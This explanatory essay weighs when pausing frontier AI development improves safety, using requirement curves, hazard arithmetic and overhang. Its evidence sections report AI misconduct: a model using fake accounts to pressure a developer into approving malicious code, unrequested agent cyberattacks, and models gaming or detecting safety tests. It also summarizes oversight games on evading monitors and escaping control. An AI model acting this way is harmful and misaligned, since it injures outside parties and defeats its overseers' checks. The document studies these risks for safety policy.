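# When Pausing AI Development Improves Safety, and How the Answer Depends on the Safety Effort Required

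## What a pause is meant to buy

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to building AI systems more capable than existing ones. A company could adopt one, a government could impose one on the companies in its territory, or several governments could agree on one. Supporters want time for legislation and public debate, among other things, but the central argument concerns research. Making a powerful AI system safe takes work and time, and companies may be building more powerful systems faster than anyone is learning how to make them safe. A pause would let safety research catch up.

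Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sets out both the case for a pause and its risks. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but writes there in a personal capacity.) If developers lack the time, at each stage, to make sure that the next generation of systems will stay under human control, then at some stage they will fail, and Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that everyone dies as a result. But a pause can backfire by ceding ground to a less careful rival, or by letting progress build up and then reach a society that has had no chance to adapt to it. The extra time is therefore worth having only under certain conditions, which simple arithmetic can help identify.

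### How companies build frontier AI, and what safety research adds

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given date. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, build these systems. Their main input is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and works, and a better algorithm produces the same ability with fewer chips. Training is the long computation in which the chips run the learning algorithm over large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve.

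*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a frontier lab that divides its compute among three uses: serving customers (inference), capability research and safety research. Capability research includes both training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. In Gan's numerical scenario, customers get 45 per cent of the compute, capability research 50 and safety research 5. These shares are illustrative, but the uses do compete, since a lab can't train its next model on a chip that researchers are using to test another.

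AI research is also unusual in that its product can do the research. As models improve, the work that leads to the next model speeds up. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, calls the critical stretch the *takeoff period*. It begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper uses 1.5 years as an example of how long this period might last if nobody slows down.

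Safety research covers several kinds of work. Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, so that researchers need not rely only on its behaviour. Testing and evaluation look for dangerous abilities or bad conduct before a model's public release, and increasingly during training. Safety research overlaps with capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, so it suggests that regulators make companies publish what they do with their safety compute. A company that used that compute to improve its products would then bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

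### The terms of the calculation

*Capability level*, or C, is a single number for how powerful the most advanced AI systems are. Gan's index, for example, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. A single number is convenient but sometimes misleading. Carlsmith points out that a narrow system, or one that does not act on its own, might deliver many of the same benefits with much less of the danger, and a one-dimensional scale cannot show that difference.

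*Safety stock*, or S, is the accumulated results of safety research available at a given date. If researchers discover a method for detecting deception in March, it is still in the stock in September, when they apply it to a newer model. One can measure the stock by what went into it, for instance in researcher-years, or by how much protection it gives, as Gan does. The second measure is closer to what matters but much harder to obtain, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

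The *requirement curve*, R(C), gives the safety stock needed to keep risk tolerable at each capability level. If today's systems require 50 researcher-years of accumulated work and the next generation will require 80, the curve rises by 30 between them. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, plots this idea with capability on the horizontal axis and the safety level needed to avert the danger on the vertical axis. How much risk is tolerable is a choice, so Cotton-Barratt draws a separate line for each level of risk that people might accept. The line for accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is higher than the line for accepting one in ten. The lines are probably close together for a well-understood technology, but they may be far apart for AI because we may have little idea how hard the problem is.

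The *margin* is the safety stock minus the requirement, and a negative margin is a *shortfall*. In the example above, developers with a stock of 60 have a margin of 10 today and would have a shortfall of 20 if they built the next generation tomorrow.

A *pause* temporarily stops frontier AI from advancing. In the simplest option the AI Futures Project proposes, the government would make companies use all their compute to serve customers with existing models. A *slowdown* makes frontier AI advance more slowly. The project's second option would reserve 70 per cent of compute for customers, 25 per cent for published safety research, and the remaining 5 per cent for making models more capable. The phrase "pacing the frontier", which became common in 2026, covers both pauses and slowdowns.

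An *overhang* is a build-up of chips, algorithms or other inputs during a pause that lets capability jump or speed up when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples every year, so a lab that halts capability research for a year and then gives it the same share of compute as before would have four times the research compute it would otherwise have had at the same stage of research. On Gan's assumptions, the research would then go twice as fast. Alternatively, the lab could follow its original schedule a year late by giving capability research one eighth of its compute instead of one half, and use the rest for safety. Whether the extra compute makes the lab's work more dangerous or safer therefore depends on how the lab may use it after the pause.

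### Two kinds of danger

*Hazard* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). In an example from Gan, a hazard of 0.01 a month for twelve months gives an H of 0.12, or roughly an 11 per cent chance. In these terms, a shortfall is a hazard above the level that people have decided to tolerate.

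Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in dividing hazard by its source. *State hazard* accrues with time spent at a capability level. A model already in use can act against its developers' intentions in any month it runs, so twelve months of use carry more of this danger than six. *Step hazard* accrues with each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained, stronger model, whether the lab took three months or thirty to get there. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to accrue.

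Because state hazard builds up over time, slowing development without learning more about safety raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a developer takes 18 months to climb from one capability level to another, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a further 0.30 from the steps combined. The total is 0.66, which means a 48 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the developer takes 36 months instead and learns nothing in the extra time, state hazard doubles to 0.72, the steps still contribute 0.30, and the chance rises to 64 per cent. If the extra time produced research that halved both kinds of hazard throughout, the total would fall to 0.51 and the chance to 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with any others, too, a delay improves safety only if the research done during it removes more hazard than the extra time adds.

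### The basic disagreement

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether a pause helps, because they hold different pictures of the requirement curve.

One possibility is that a fixed amount of safety work is enough. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, once builders know how to use fire-resistant materials, they can put up much larger buildings without solving the problem again. Suppose AI is similar and the safety work takes 100 researcher-years in total. If researchers have done 60 and add 10 a year, a delay of up to four years lets them finish more of the work before stronger systems arrive, but a fifth year adds nothing because the work is already done.

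On the other view, the amount of safety work needed rises with capability, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Delay may still help here, but how much depends on how fast the requirement rises and how fast research adds to the stock of safety work. Suppose the stock exactly matches the requirement today, the requirement rises by 15 units a year when the frontier moves at its usual speed, and research adds 10 units a year. Without a pause, developers fall short immediately. A one-year pause gives them a margin of 10 units, which is gone two years after development resumes.

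A pause can even leave developers with less safety research than if they had never paused. Safety researchers may need *frontier access*, the ability to study and use the most capable models, and in a year without new models they might add only 2 units of research instead of 10. An overhang might then push the requirement up by 20 units a year once work resumes. A climb of 30 units would take a year and a half instead of two years, so researchers would lose half a year of work, or 5 units. The developers would reach the same capability level with 3 fewer units of safety research than without the pause.

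Most disagreement about pauses is over which of these cases we are in. The real curve may also level off late, or rise to a peak and then fall, rather than stay flat or climb steadily.

### Why the question is live

In July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,386 signatures by September. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that international action was needed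 because no company or country will slow down alone. On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower improvement in capabilities, which he explicitly distinguished from a halt. He argued that this was needed because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each lab, moves on to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. A follow-up in November added principles for legislation.

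In the essay, Amodei also says that the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that spending an extra year or two studying current models, however, could greatly reduce the risk. This is the informed judgement of someone who runs a lab rather than a measurement.

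Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay's direction within the day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not; he thinks competition will push companies to make their models safe without a joint slowdown (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that the concern is genuine but objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that evaluators without government power behind them will end up serving the industry.

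The sceptical response most relevant to how long a pause can last came from David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, who argued that a slowdown lets adversaries without the same scruples catch up. Amodei largely agrees, saying that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Using the AI Futures Project's figures, Gan estimates that lead at four to eight months and the time a rival would need to catch up with a halted frontier at about a year. But the AI Futures Project also argues that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy and less to steal. The objection therefore sets a fairly tight limit on how long one country can pause alone, but it does not show that a pause within that limit would be useless.

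### What a judge of a pause has to work out

Anyone weighing a particular proposal needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How does the required safety effort change as capability rises?
2. Given that curve, does the pause add enough to the safety stock to close the shortfall, and for how long after the restart?
3. What keeps advancing in the meantime? Even with all compute serving customers, the AI Futures Project expects engineers to go on making models cheaper to run, and companies might prepare training data for later.
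4. How much safety research can people do without newer models to study?
5. What is each month of delay worth, once state hazard and the postponed benefits of AI count against it?
6. When should the pause begin, and how long should it last? Carlsmith doubts that a single long stop is the right picture at all, and prefers a check that applies again at each new level of capability.
7. What would the actual proposal stop, whom would it leave out, and who would verify that the companies had complied?

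## Deciding how the required safety effort changes with capability

Nobody has measured how the required safety effort changes with capability, so anyone judging a pause has to work with possible curves. Cotton-Barratt's framework allows for a requirement that levels off, one that keeps climbing, and many possibilities in between.

### Safety tax functions

Cotton-Barratt calls a problem "once-and-done" if, once someone has found a solution, applying it takes almost no resources compared with the technology as a whole, and "ongoing" if the work keeps growing, as in computer security. Most real problems are a mix of the two. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits to a message so that the receiver can repair mistakes, permanently solved the problem of noisy lines, but they use a little capacity on every message. Security engineers often find a clean fix for a particular vulnerability,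 even though new ones keep appearing.

To compare safety with capability in a common unit, Cotton-Barratt measures both by their inputs, meaning the dollars or researcher-months one would expect to spend to reach a given level. The ratio of safety to capability is the *safety tax*. If a technology has absorbed 1,000 researcher-months of capability work and needs 100 of safety work, the tax is 10 per cent. Measured by current spending, the tax is also 10 per cent for Gan's illustrative lab, which puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability and 5 per cent into safety. It would be 500 per cent for a lab under the AI Futures Project's slowdown, with 25 per cent on safety and 5 per cent on capability. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the totals mix research, which a company does once, with the work of applying safety measures to every system, so the graph depends somewhat on how much of each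 the company does.

Spending on a technology can grow by several factors of ten over its history, so an ordinary graph squeezes the early years into a corner. Cotton-Barratt therefore uses logarithmic scales on both axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount. A constant tax τ means S = τC, so log S = log τ + log C, which is a 45-degree line whose height depends on the tax. Where the requirement rises more steeply than 45 degrees, the required tax is increasing. A company that always pays a 10 per cent tax stays safe as long as the requirement lies below the 10 per cent line. His final version of the graph puts the tax on the vertical axis.

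He expects that graph to have a peak. A technology too weak to hurt anyone needs hardly any safety work. At full maturity, when no general discoveries about it remain, companies pay only to apply known measures. Somewhere in between, they must also pay for unfinished research. There could be several peaks, or none above the final level if researchers finish the safety work early. The height of the peak matters most for coordination, since a tax that never exceeds 0.1 per cent is easy to bear, while one of a thousand times capability spending would take extraordinary cooperation. The suddenness of the rise matters next, because just after a large jump in capability almost all additional work might have to go to safety. People may also accept a high tax more readily if it is brief. The last factor is the level at which the tax settles, since competition will have years to erode whatever safety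 spending is still required.

All of this assumes a fixed tolerance for risk. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate line, which he calls a contour, for each tolerance. One can also start from the safety tax that companies will actually accept and use the contours to read off the risk it implies. That risk may be uncomfortably high. The safety research group Redwood Research, in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, expects AI companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 per cent risk of AI takeover per year, and doubts that any regulator would knowingly write such a number into law. Someone who tolerates less risk than a company does may therefore find its safety effort inadequate when the company considers it more than enough, even if they agree on every fact about AI. The contours may move closer together as researchers learn how hard the problem is, or stay far apart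 if research never settles that question.

### Four candidate curves

| Curve | Formula | Safety tax, R/C | View of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | R = k | k/C, falling | Researchers find a solution once and it carries over to stronger systems |
| Proportional | R = kC | k, constant | Equal advances bring equal amounts of new safety work |
| Accelerating | R = kC^n, with n above 1 | kC^(n−1), rising | Each advance brings more new safety work than the last |
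| Peaked | R = kC^n up to C = p, then kp^n × (p/C) | Rises, then falls | The hard stretch is in the middle |

In these formulas, k sets the height of the curve, n sets its steepness, and p is the capability level at the peak. The formula for the falling half of the peaked curve is chosen for convenience rather than derived from a theory.

The flat formula describes only the plateau. Before the plateau, the required safety effort must rise from near zero, because harmless systems need no safety work. People who think the danger is small at every capability level are assuming something close to a flat curve with a low k. For example, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun as putting the chance of losing control of superhuman AI near zero. A flat curve can also be high, if the one solution takes decades to find.

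Most proposals to give safety a fixed share of spending implicitly rely on a proportional curve. Redwood Research suggests measuring the burden of a safety measure by how much it slows all the developer's work, for example by 20 per cent. If a 20 per cent slowdown is enough today and will be enough at every later capability level, the curve is proportional or gentler, but Redwood Research does not assume that it will remain enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a position consistent with a proportional curve, in which the problems are hard but within reach of Anthropic's existing approaches, and companies mainly need care and operational excellence. On that view, more powerful models require more of the same work.

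The accelerating curve fits the views of people who are fairly content with today's models but alarmed about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Hubinger gives no formula, and a steep proportional curve would also fit, but his views make most sense together if the difficulty grows faster than the record so far suggests. According to Engels and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and Alan Turing went further and thought loss of control was the default outcome for superintelligence.

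Cotton-Barratt holds the peaked view, but his peak is in the tax, which can fall while the required stock keeps rising. Suppose capability investment goes from 10 to 20 to 40 units while the tax goes from 10 per cent to 50 and back to 30. The required stock is then 1, 10 and 12 units. The stock falls only if later systems need less total safety work than earlier ones. Cotton-Barratt suggests they might, because the first ways of building a very capable mind may need elaborate safeguards and supervision, while later designs might think safely by design. The difference between a falling tax and a falling stock matters for a pause because a fall in the required stock gives developers a safety margin without extra work.

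### Why the peak might come at moderate superintelligence

In a follow-up essay on AI, Cotton-Barratt places the highest required safety effort at mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are somewhat better than humans at research and strategic planning but not yet far better.

He argues that the requirement is low before that stage because a hostile system about as clever as a person would have few options. It would struggle to build its own power base, and it would need an enormous amount of compute to run a leading AI lab in secret. It might instead hide inside an existing lab and steer the work. But the lab holds the physical power and can search for it, so the system would have to keep an overwhelming advantage in information. His argument covers only existential danger, and a system that can't end civilisation may still do serious damage.

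He expects strong superintelligence to require less safety effort because moderately superintelligent systems will already have worked out much of the general theory of how to align and supervise minds smarter than oneself. He also expects people to see the danger more clearly by then and to agree more easily to put effort into safety.

The range between mild and strong superintelligence is dangerous partly because AI does the research. The required safety effort rises if companies automate capability research before safety research, and falls if the order is reversed. Before mild superintelligence, human-speed progress limits the gap between the two kinds of automation, and strong superintelligence could presumably automate both. In between, one could get far ahead of the other. Cotton-Barratt concedes that this argument is symmetrical and that safety research could be automated first. He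 suspects it won't be, because a capability researcher can often score a result with a simple metric, whereas good safety work may require a kind of philosophical judgement that AI acquires late.

The curve's descent is the weak point because it depends on moderately superintelligent systems doing a great deal of trustworthy safety research when their trustworthiness is most in doubt. Someone who doubts that humans could check that research has no reason to expect the curve to come down and should use the accelerating one instead. Cotton-Barratt also acknowledges that a new approach to building AI could make earlier safety methods obsolete. He has modest confidence in the whole picture and offers it to give others something definite to correct.

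The period when AI automates its own development may be close. The evaluation group METR assessed how far Anthropic's models had automated research and development. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July 2026 posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

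### How the choice of units changes the shape

The shape of the curve relating required safety effort to capability depends partly on how capability is scored. Suppose an index gives four successive models capability scores (C) of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they require safety stocks (R) of 10, 40, 90 and 160. The formula is R = 10C², an accelerating curve. A second analyst squares the index, so the same models, with the same required safety stocks, score 1, 4, 9 and 16 on the new scale C′. The formula is now R = 10C′, a straight line.

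Using the safety requirement itself as the capability scale turns any curve that rises throughout into a straight line. This matters in practice because analysts plot AI progress against compute, the logarithm of compute, chess-style ratings and the length of task a model can finish, and the same requirement would curve differently on each. Saying that n equals 2 is therefore meaningful only if the scale is specified.

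Measuring capability by inputs gives it a definite scale, which is a good reason for Cotton-Barratt's choice. But AI makes that scale less definite, because a researcher-month produces more when models do much of the work. A researcher-month in 2026 is therefore not the same unit as one in 2023.

Several conclusions don't depend on the labels:

- The stock that a named model requires is the same whatever score it has, as long as the unit of safety stays fixed.
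- If one model requires more than another, or the same amount, relabelling leaves that order alone. A flat curve therefore stays flat, and the same model sits at the peak.
- A margin on a given date remains a margin, and a shortfall remains a shortfall.
- The requirement rises by the same amount per year. If the four models above come out a year apart, the requirement goes up by 30, then 50, then 70 on either scale. On the squared index capability itself moves 3, 5 and 7 points a year, which exactly makes up for the straighter line. In symbols, dR/dt = R′(C) × dC/dt, and the two factors on the right change in opposite directions.

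The choice of labels affects how abrupt the peak looks on the graph, but not how many months it takes to arrive. It is therefore safer to argue about named systems and dates than about the graph's curvature. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly tracks changes, rather than absolute levels, in a closely related quantity called oversight demand, which is the amount of oversight that the process of AI research needs. The paper also separates the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company carries out, since a company may skip a check to save time or money. The same distinction applies to safety stock, because a safety method protects people only if it is used.

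### Experiments with weak overseers and strong systems

The best numbers on how safety work scales come from research on *scalable oversight*, in which weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger, untrusted ones. Engels and colleagues treat this as a contest between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to avoid being caught. They had language models play both roles in four games and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers.

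They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off once more ability no longer helps. A simple counting game showed all three phases. For the four oversight games, they fitted lines for Guards and Houdinis and calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

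| Game | What the Guard must do | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one player secretly working against them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right, from the transcript | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw inserted in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
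| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, over five simulated months | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. A judge who tossed a coin would score 50 per cent in debate, so debate may not be the exception it appears to be. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a similar pattern in its survey of earlier work on weak models judging strong ones, with oversight working in some conditions and breaking down when the gap becomes too large.

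The table shows that success falls as the *gap* between overseer and system grows, but the requirement curve concerns the *level* of the system, so the table doesn't prove that the curve accelerates. If trusted overseers improve as fast as the systems they watch, the gap stays constant, and the outcome depends on which side gains more from extra ability. In three of the four games, the Guards gained more. Backdoor Code is the worrying exception, but stronger models gained there mostly by writing backdoors that ran properly, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

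Engels and colleagues also ask whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap, with each trusted model vetting a slightly stronger one, which then joins the chain. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, in an invented game, that both sides gain equally from general ability, Guards have a 400-point edge over equally able Houdinis, and the target is 800 points stronger than the first Guard. In a single step, the Guard is a net 400 points behind and succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps have a 50 per cent chance each, or 25 per cent overall. With four steps, the Guard leads by 200 points each time and wins 76 per cent of the contests, for 33 per cent overall. With eight steps, the overall chance falls to 27 per cent because there are more chances to fail. If Guards have no edge, adding steps lowers the overall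 chance, so one step is best. The safety work needed to reach a given level can therefore depend on the size of the steps taken to get there, which a curve based only on C can't capture.

The games differ greatly from the real problem. Researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, which may look quite different from deception that a model learns in training. The escapes were only simulated, and the players were models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far weaker than the systems of late 2026.

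### What tests of successive models add

Anthropic has rated the risk from its own models in a short series of reports. For its summer 2025 models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", according to a blog commentary on the new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is what one would expect if the safety requirement was rising faster than the safety stock. However, the ratings are qualitative and describe the risk left after safety work, so they track the margin, and one can't recover the requirement from them without knowing the stock.

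Behaviour in tests is more concrete. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. With so few runs, the underlying rate of such behaviour could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

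Newer models did better. If capability alone drove bad behaviour, they should have done worse, so the result seems to favour a flatter curve. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about the reason. Better training may have made the newer models safer, which would mean that the safety stock grew. Or the models may have detected that they were being tested, in which case the test no longer measures what it used to. METR's review (2026) of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already raised the possibility that awareness of testing weakens such assessments. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues more broadly that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach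 models to do well on the alignment tests companies report.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) bears most directly on how the required safety effort changes with capability. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have supposed. The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal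 report. The company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

If they are right, developers have a margin today because the required safety effort is still low, and that margin would shrink as capability rises even if safety work got no worse. This counts against the curve already being flat, since on a flat curve a more capable model would need no more protection than this one. The requirement could still level off soon, keep climbing steadily or shoot up.

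This evidence doesn't cover systems much stronger than today's. Humans can still check a good part of what current models do, and the problem is hardest when they can't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its own argument, that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Extrapolating smoothly from past models would not predict such a change. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even months ahead.

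### Working with more than one curve

A small example shows how little we can infer from the early part of a curve. In this example, today's capability is level 1 and requires a safety stock of 10 units, n is 2, and the peak is at level 3.

| Capability level | Flat | Proportional | Accelerating | Peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
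| 5 | 10 | 50 | 250 | 54 |

If researchers study the model at level 1.2 and estimate that it requires 12 units of safety effort, with an error of up to 25% either way, the true figure could be anything from 9 to 15. All four curves fall within that range, but by level 5 they differ by a factor of 25. The accelerating and peaked curves are identical up to the peak, so researchers could not distinguish them with any measurement taken before it.

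The practical approach is to run the whole calculation with two or three curves and see whether the answer changes. Often it won't. If developers will have a stock of 16 units when the frontier reaches level 1.2, they have a margin on every curve, and decision-makers can approve that step without first settling the theory of alignment. If developers will have 40 units at level 3, they have a margin of 30 on the flat curve and 10 on the proportional one, but a shortfall of 50 on the other two. The recommendation then depends on the choice of curve, and whoever makes it should say which one they used.

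The flat, proportional and accelerating curves are enough for a pause that covers only the next generation or two of models. The peaked curve is worth adding when a proposal spans most of the takeoff period, because it is the only one in which developers have too little safety effort at level 3 but more than enough at level 5, if they have 60 units by then and get that far safely.

Averaging the curves is a mistake. With equal weights on the three simpler ones, the requirement at level 3 comes to about 43 units, so a stock of 45 looks sufficient, but it is only half of what is needed if the accelerating curve is right. It would be better to gather evidence that narrows the uncertainty. A lab could log how many researcher-months and how much compute it took to bring each new model up to the same safety standard, using testers who had no part in the training. Dated figures from three or four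 generations of models would show whether the required effort was growing, regardless of the scale used for capability.

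## Calculating whether a pause closes the gap

Once someone has chosen a requirement curve, they can calculate how a pause would change the shortfall. The calculation below uses invented numbers because nobody knows the real rates well enough to make a forecast, but it shows which ratios matter and where the answer changes sign.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith describes the problem using a single scale of capability. A developer's frontier is the most powerful system it has built so far, and its "safety range" extends to the most powerful system it could build safely. Safety research extends the range, and the developer has to keep its frontier within it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adopts this framework and concludes that developers must hold back whenever the frontier is moving beyond the safety range or looks likely to.

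The safety range gives the same information as the margin, but in capability levels instead of units of safety stock. If each capability level requires 5 units of safety stock and researchers have accumulated 10, the range ends at level 2. A developer whose frontier is at level 3 is one level outside the range, or 5 units short.

### The margin when the pause ends

Let capability be C₀ and safety stock S₀ when the pause begins, and let the pause last d years. Four yearly rates describe the rest:

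- g is the growth of capability in normal times.
- s is the growth of safety stock in normal times.
- p is the growth of safety stock during the pause.
- h is the growth of stored-up capability, the overhang, during the pause.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases for h. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a year's pause delays every later system by a year and h is zero. In the other, developers catch up to where they would have been without a pause, so h equals g. AI Impacts expects h to fall somewhere between these extremes but does not know where.

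Suppose that all the stored-up capability arrives at once when the pause ends. The frontier then jumps from C₀ to C₀ + h·d, while the safety stock has grown to S₀ + p·d. The *restart margin* is the difference between that stock and what the new frontier requires:

M = S₀ + p·d − R(C₀ + h·d)

Each further year of waiting adds p to the safety stock and h × R′ to the requirement, where R′, the slope of the curve, is the extra safety stock that one more capability level requires. Waiting longer therefore improves the restart margin only while p is greater than h × R′.

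On a flat curve the slope is zero, so waiting helps until the stock meets the requirement, however much capability builds up.

On a proportional curve, R = kC, the slope is k everywhere. If p is greater than h·k, the pause closes the shortfall after (kC₀ − S₀)/(p − h·k) years. If p is smaller, the shortfall grows for as long as the pause lasts.

On an accelerating curve, the slope gets steeper as stored capability accumulates, so a pause can help in its early months and do harm in later ones. The best time to end the pause is when the slope has risen to p/h. For R = kC², that gives a length of d = (p/(2kh) − C₀)/h. If d is zero or negative, the curve is already too steep and any pause widens the shortfall. If h is zero, there is no best length, because the frontier restarts where it stopped and every month of research helps.

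### The same capability with and without a pause

The restart margin does not measure whether a pause leaves developers better or worse off than if they had carried on. A pause that helps may still end in a larger shortfall than one that does harm.

The fair way to compare development with and without a pause is at the same capability level. On any given date, the paused frontier is usually less advanced and so requires less safety work, which can make a pause look good even if nobody learned anything during it. But developers who intend to reach the more capable systems eventually will need the larger stock of safety work when they get there.

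Take some later level C, at or above the point where the frontier restarts. Without a pause, developers need (C − C₀)/g years to reach it and arrive with a stock of S₀ + s(C − C₀)/g. With a pause, they first add p·d. They then have h·d fewer capability levels to climb, which saves them h·d/g years, but they also lose the safety research they would have done in those years. Their stock on arrival is S₀ + p·d + s(C − C₀ − h·d)/g. Subtracting the first stock from the second gives the *gain over not pausing*:

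Gain = d(p − s·h/g)

The gain is positive when p/s is greater than h/g, meaning that the pause preserves a larger fraction of normal safety research than of normal capability progress. If safety research continues at 60 per cent of its usual speed and capability builds up at 40 per cent, each year of pause gives developers an extra 0.2 years' worth of safety research at every later capability level. If safety research drops to 30 per cent instead, they lose 0.1 years' worth.

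The formula no longer includes the requirement curve, so two people who disagree about how hard alignment will become can still agree on whether a particular pause adds to the safety stock. They will disagree about how much of the required work the addition covers. An extra 4 units might finish the work on a flat curve, cover most of the work for one capability level on a proportional curve with a slope of 5, and cover less than a third of the work for one level where an accelerating curve has reached a slope of 13.

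### When the two comparisons disagree

Both tests are easier to compare in units of safety stock per capability level. Normal development produces s/g units per level, and a pause produces p/h units per level of stored-up capability. The curve of required stock rises by R′ units per level. A pause adds to the stock at later levels if p/h exceeds s/g, and it narrows the shortfall if p/h exceeds R′.

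The tests give different answers when p/h lies between the rate under normal development and the rate the curve requires. Suppose normal development produces 4 units per level, the pause produces 4.4, and the curve requires 5. The shortfall grows during the pause, but by less than it would have grown if normal development had reached the same capability.

The disagreement can also run the other way. Suppose the requirement is flat at 15, the stock is 10, the frontier is at level 3, and a normal year adds 4 units of safety and 1 level of capability. During a pause, research adds only 1 unit a year, while capability builds up by 0.3 levels a year. The pause closes the shortfall, but it takes five years, and the frontier restarts at level 4.5 with a stock of 15. Without a pause, developers would have closed the shortfall in a year and a quarter and reached level 4.5 three months later with a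 stock of 16. However, they would have spent that year and a quarter building stronger systems without enough safety research.

Which comparison to use depends on how risk responds to safety work. If catastrophe is nearly certain below the requirement and very unlikely above it, the restart margin is the right test. Reducing a shortfall from 12 units to 3 then achieves almost nothing, and the five-year pause in the last example is worthwhile despite its slowness because it avoids building anything unsafe. If each additional unit of safety work removes some of the remaining danger, the gain over not pausing is the better guide, since developers benefit from it even when they are still far short of the requirement. The restart margin can be used in this case too if the requirement is set at some probability of failure, as Carlsmith suggests, but a system that barely meets it is then hardly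 safer than one that just misses it.

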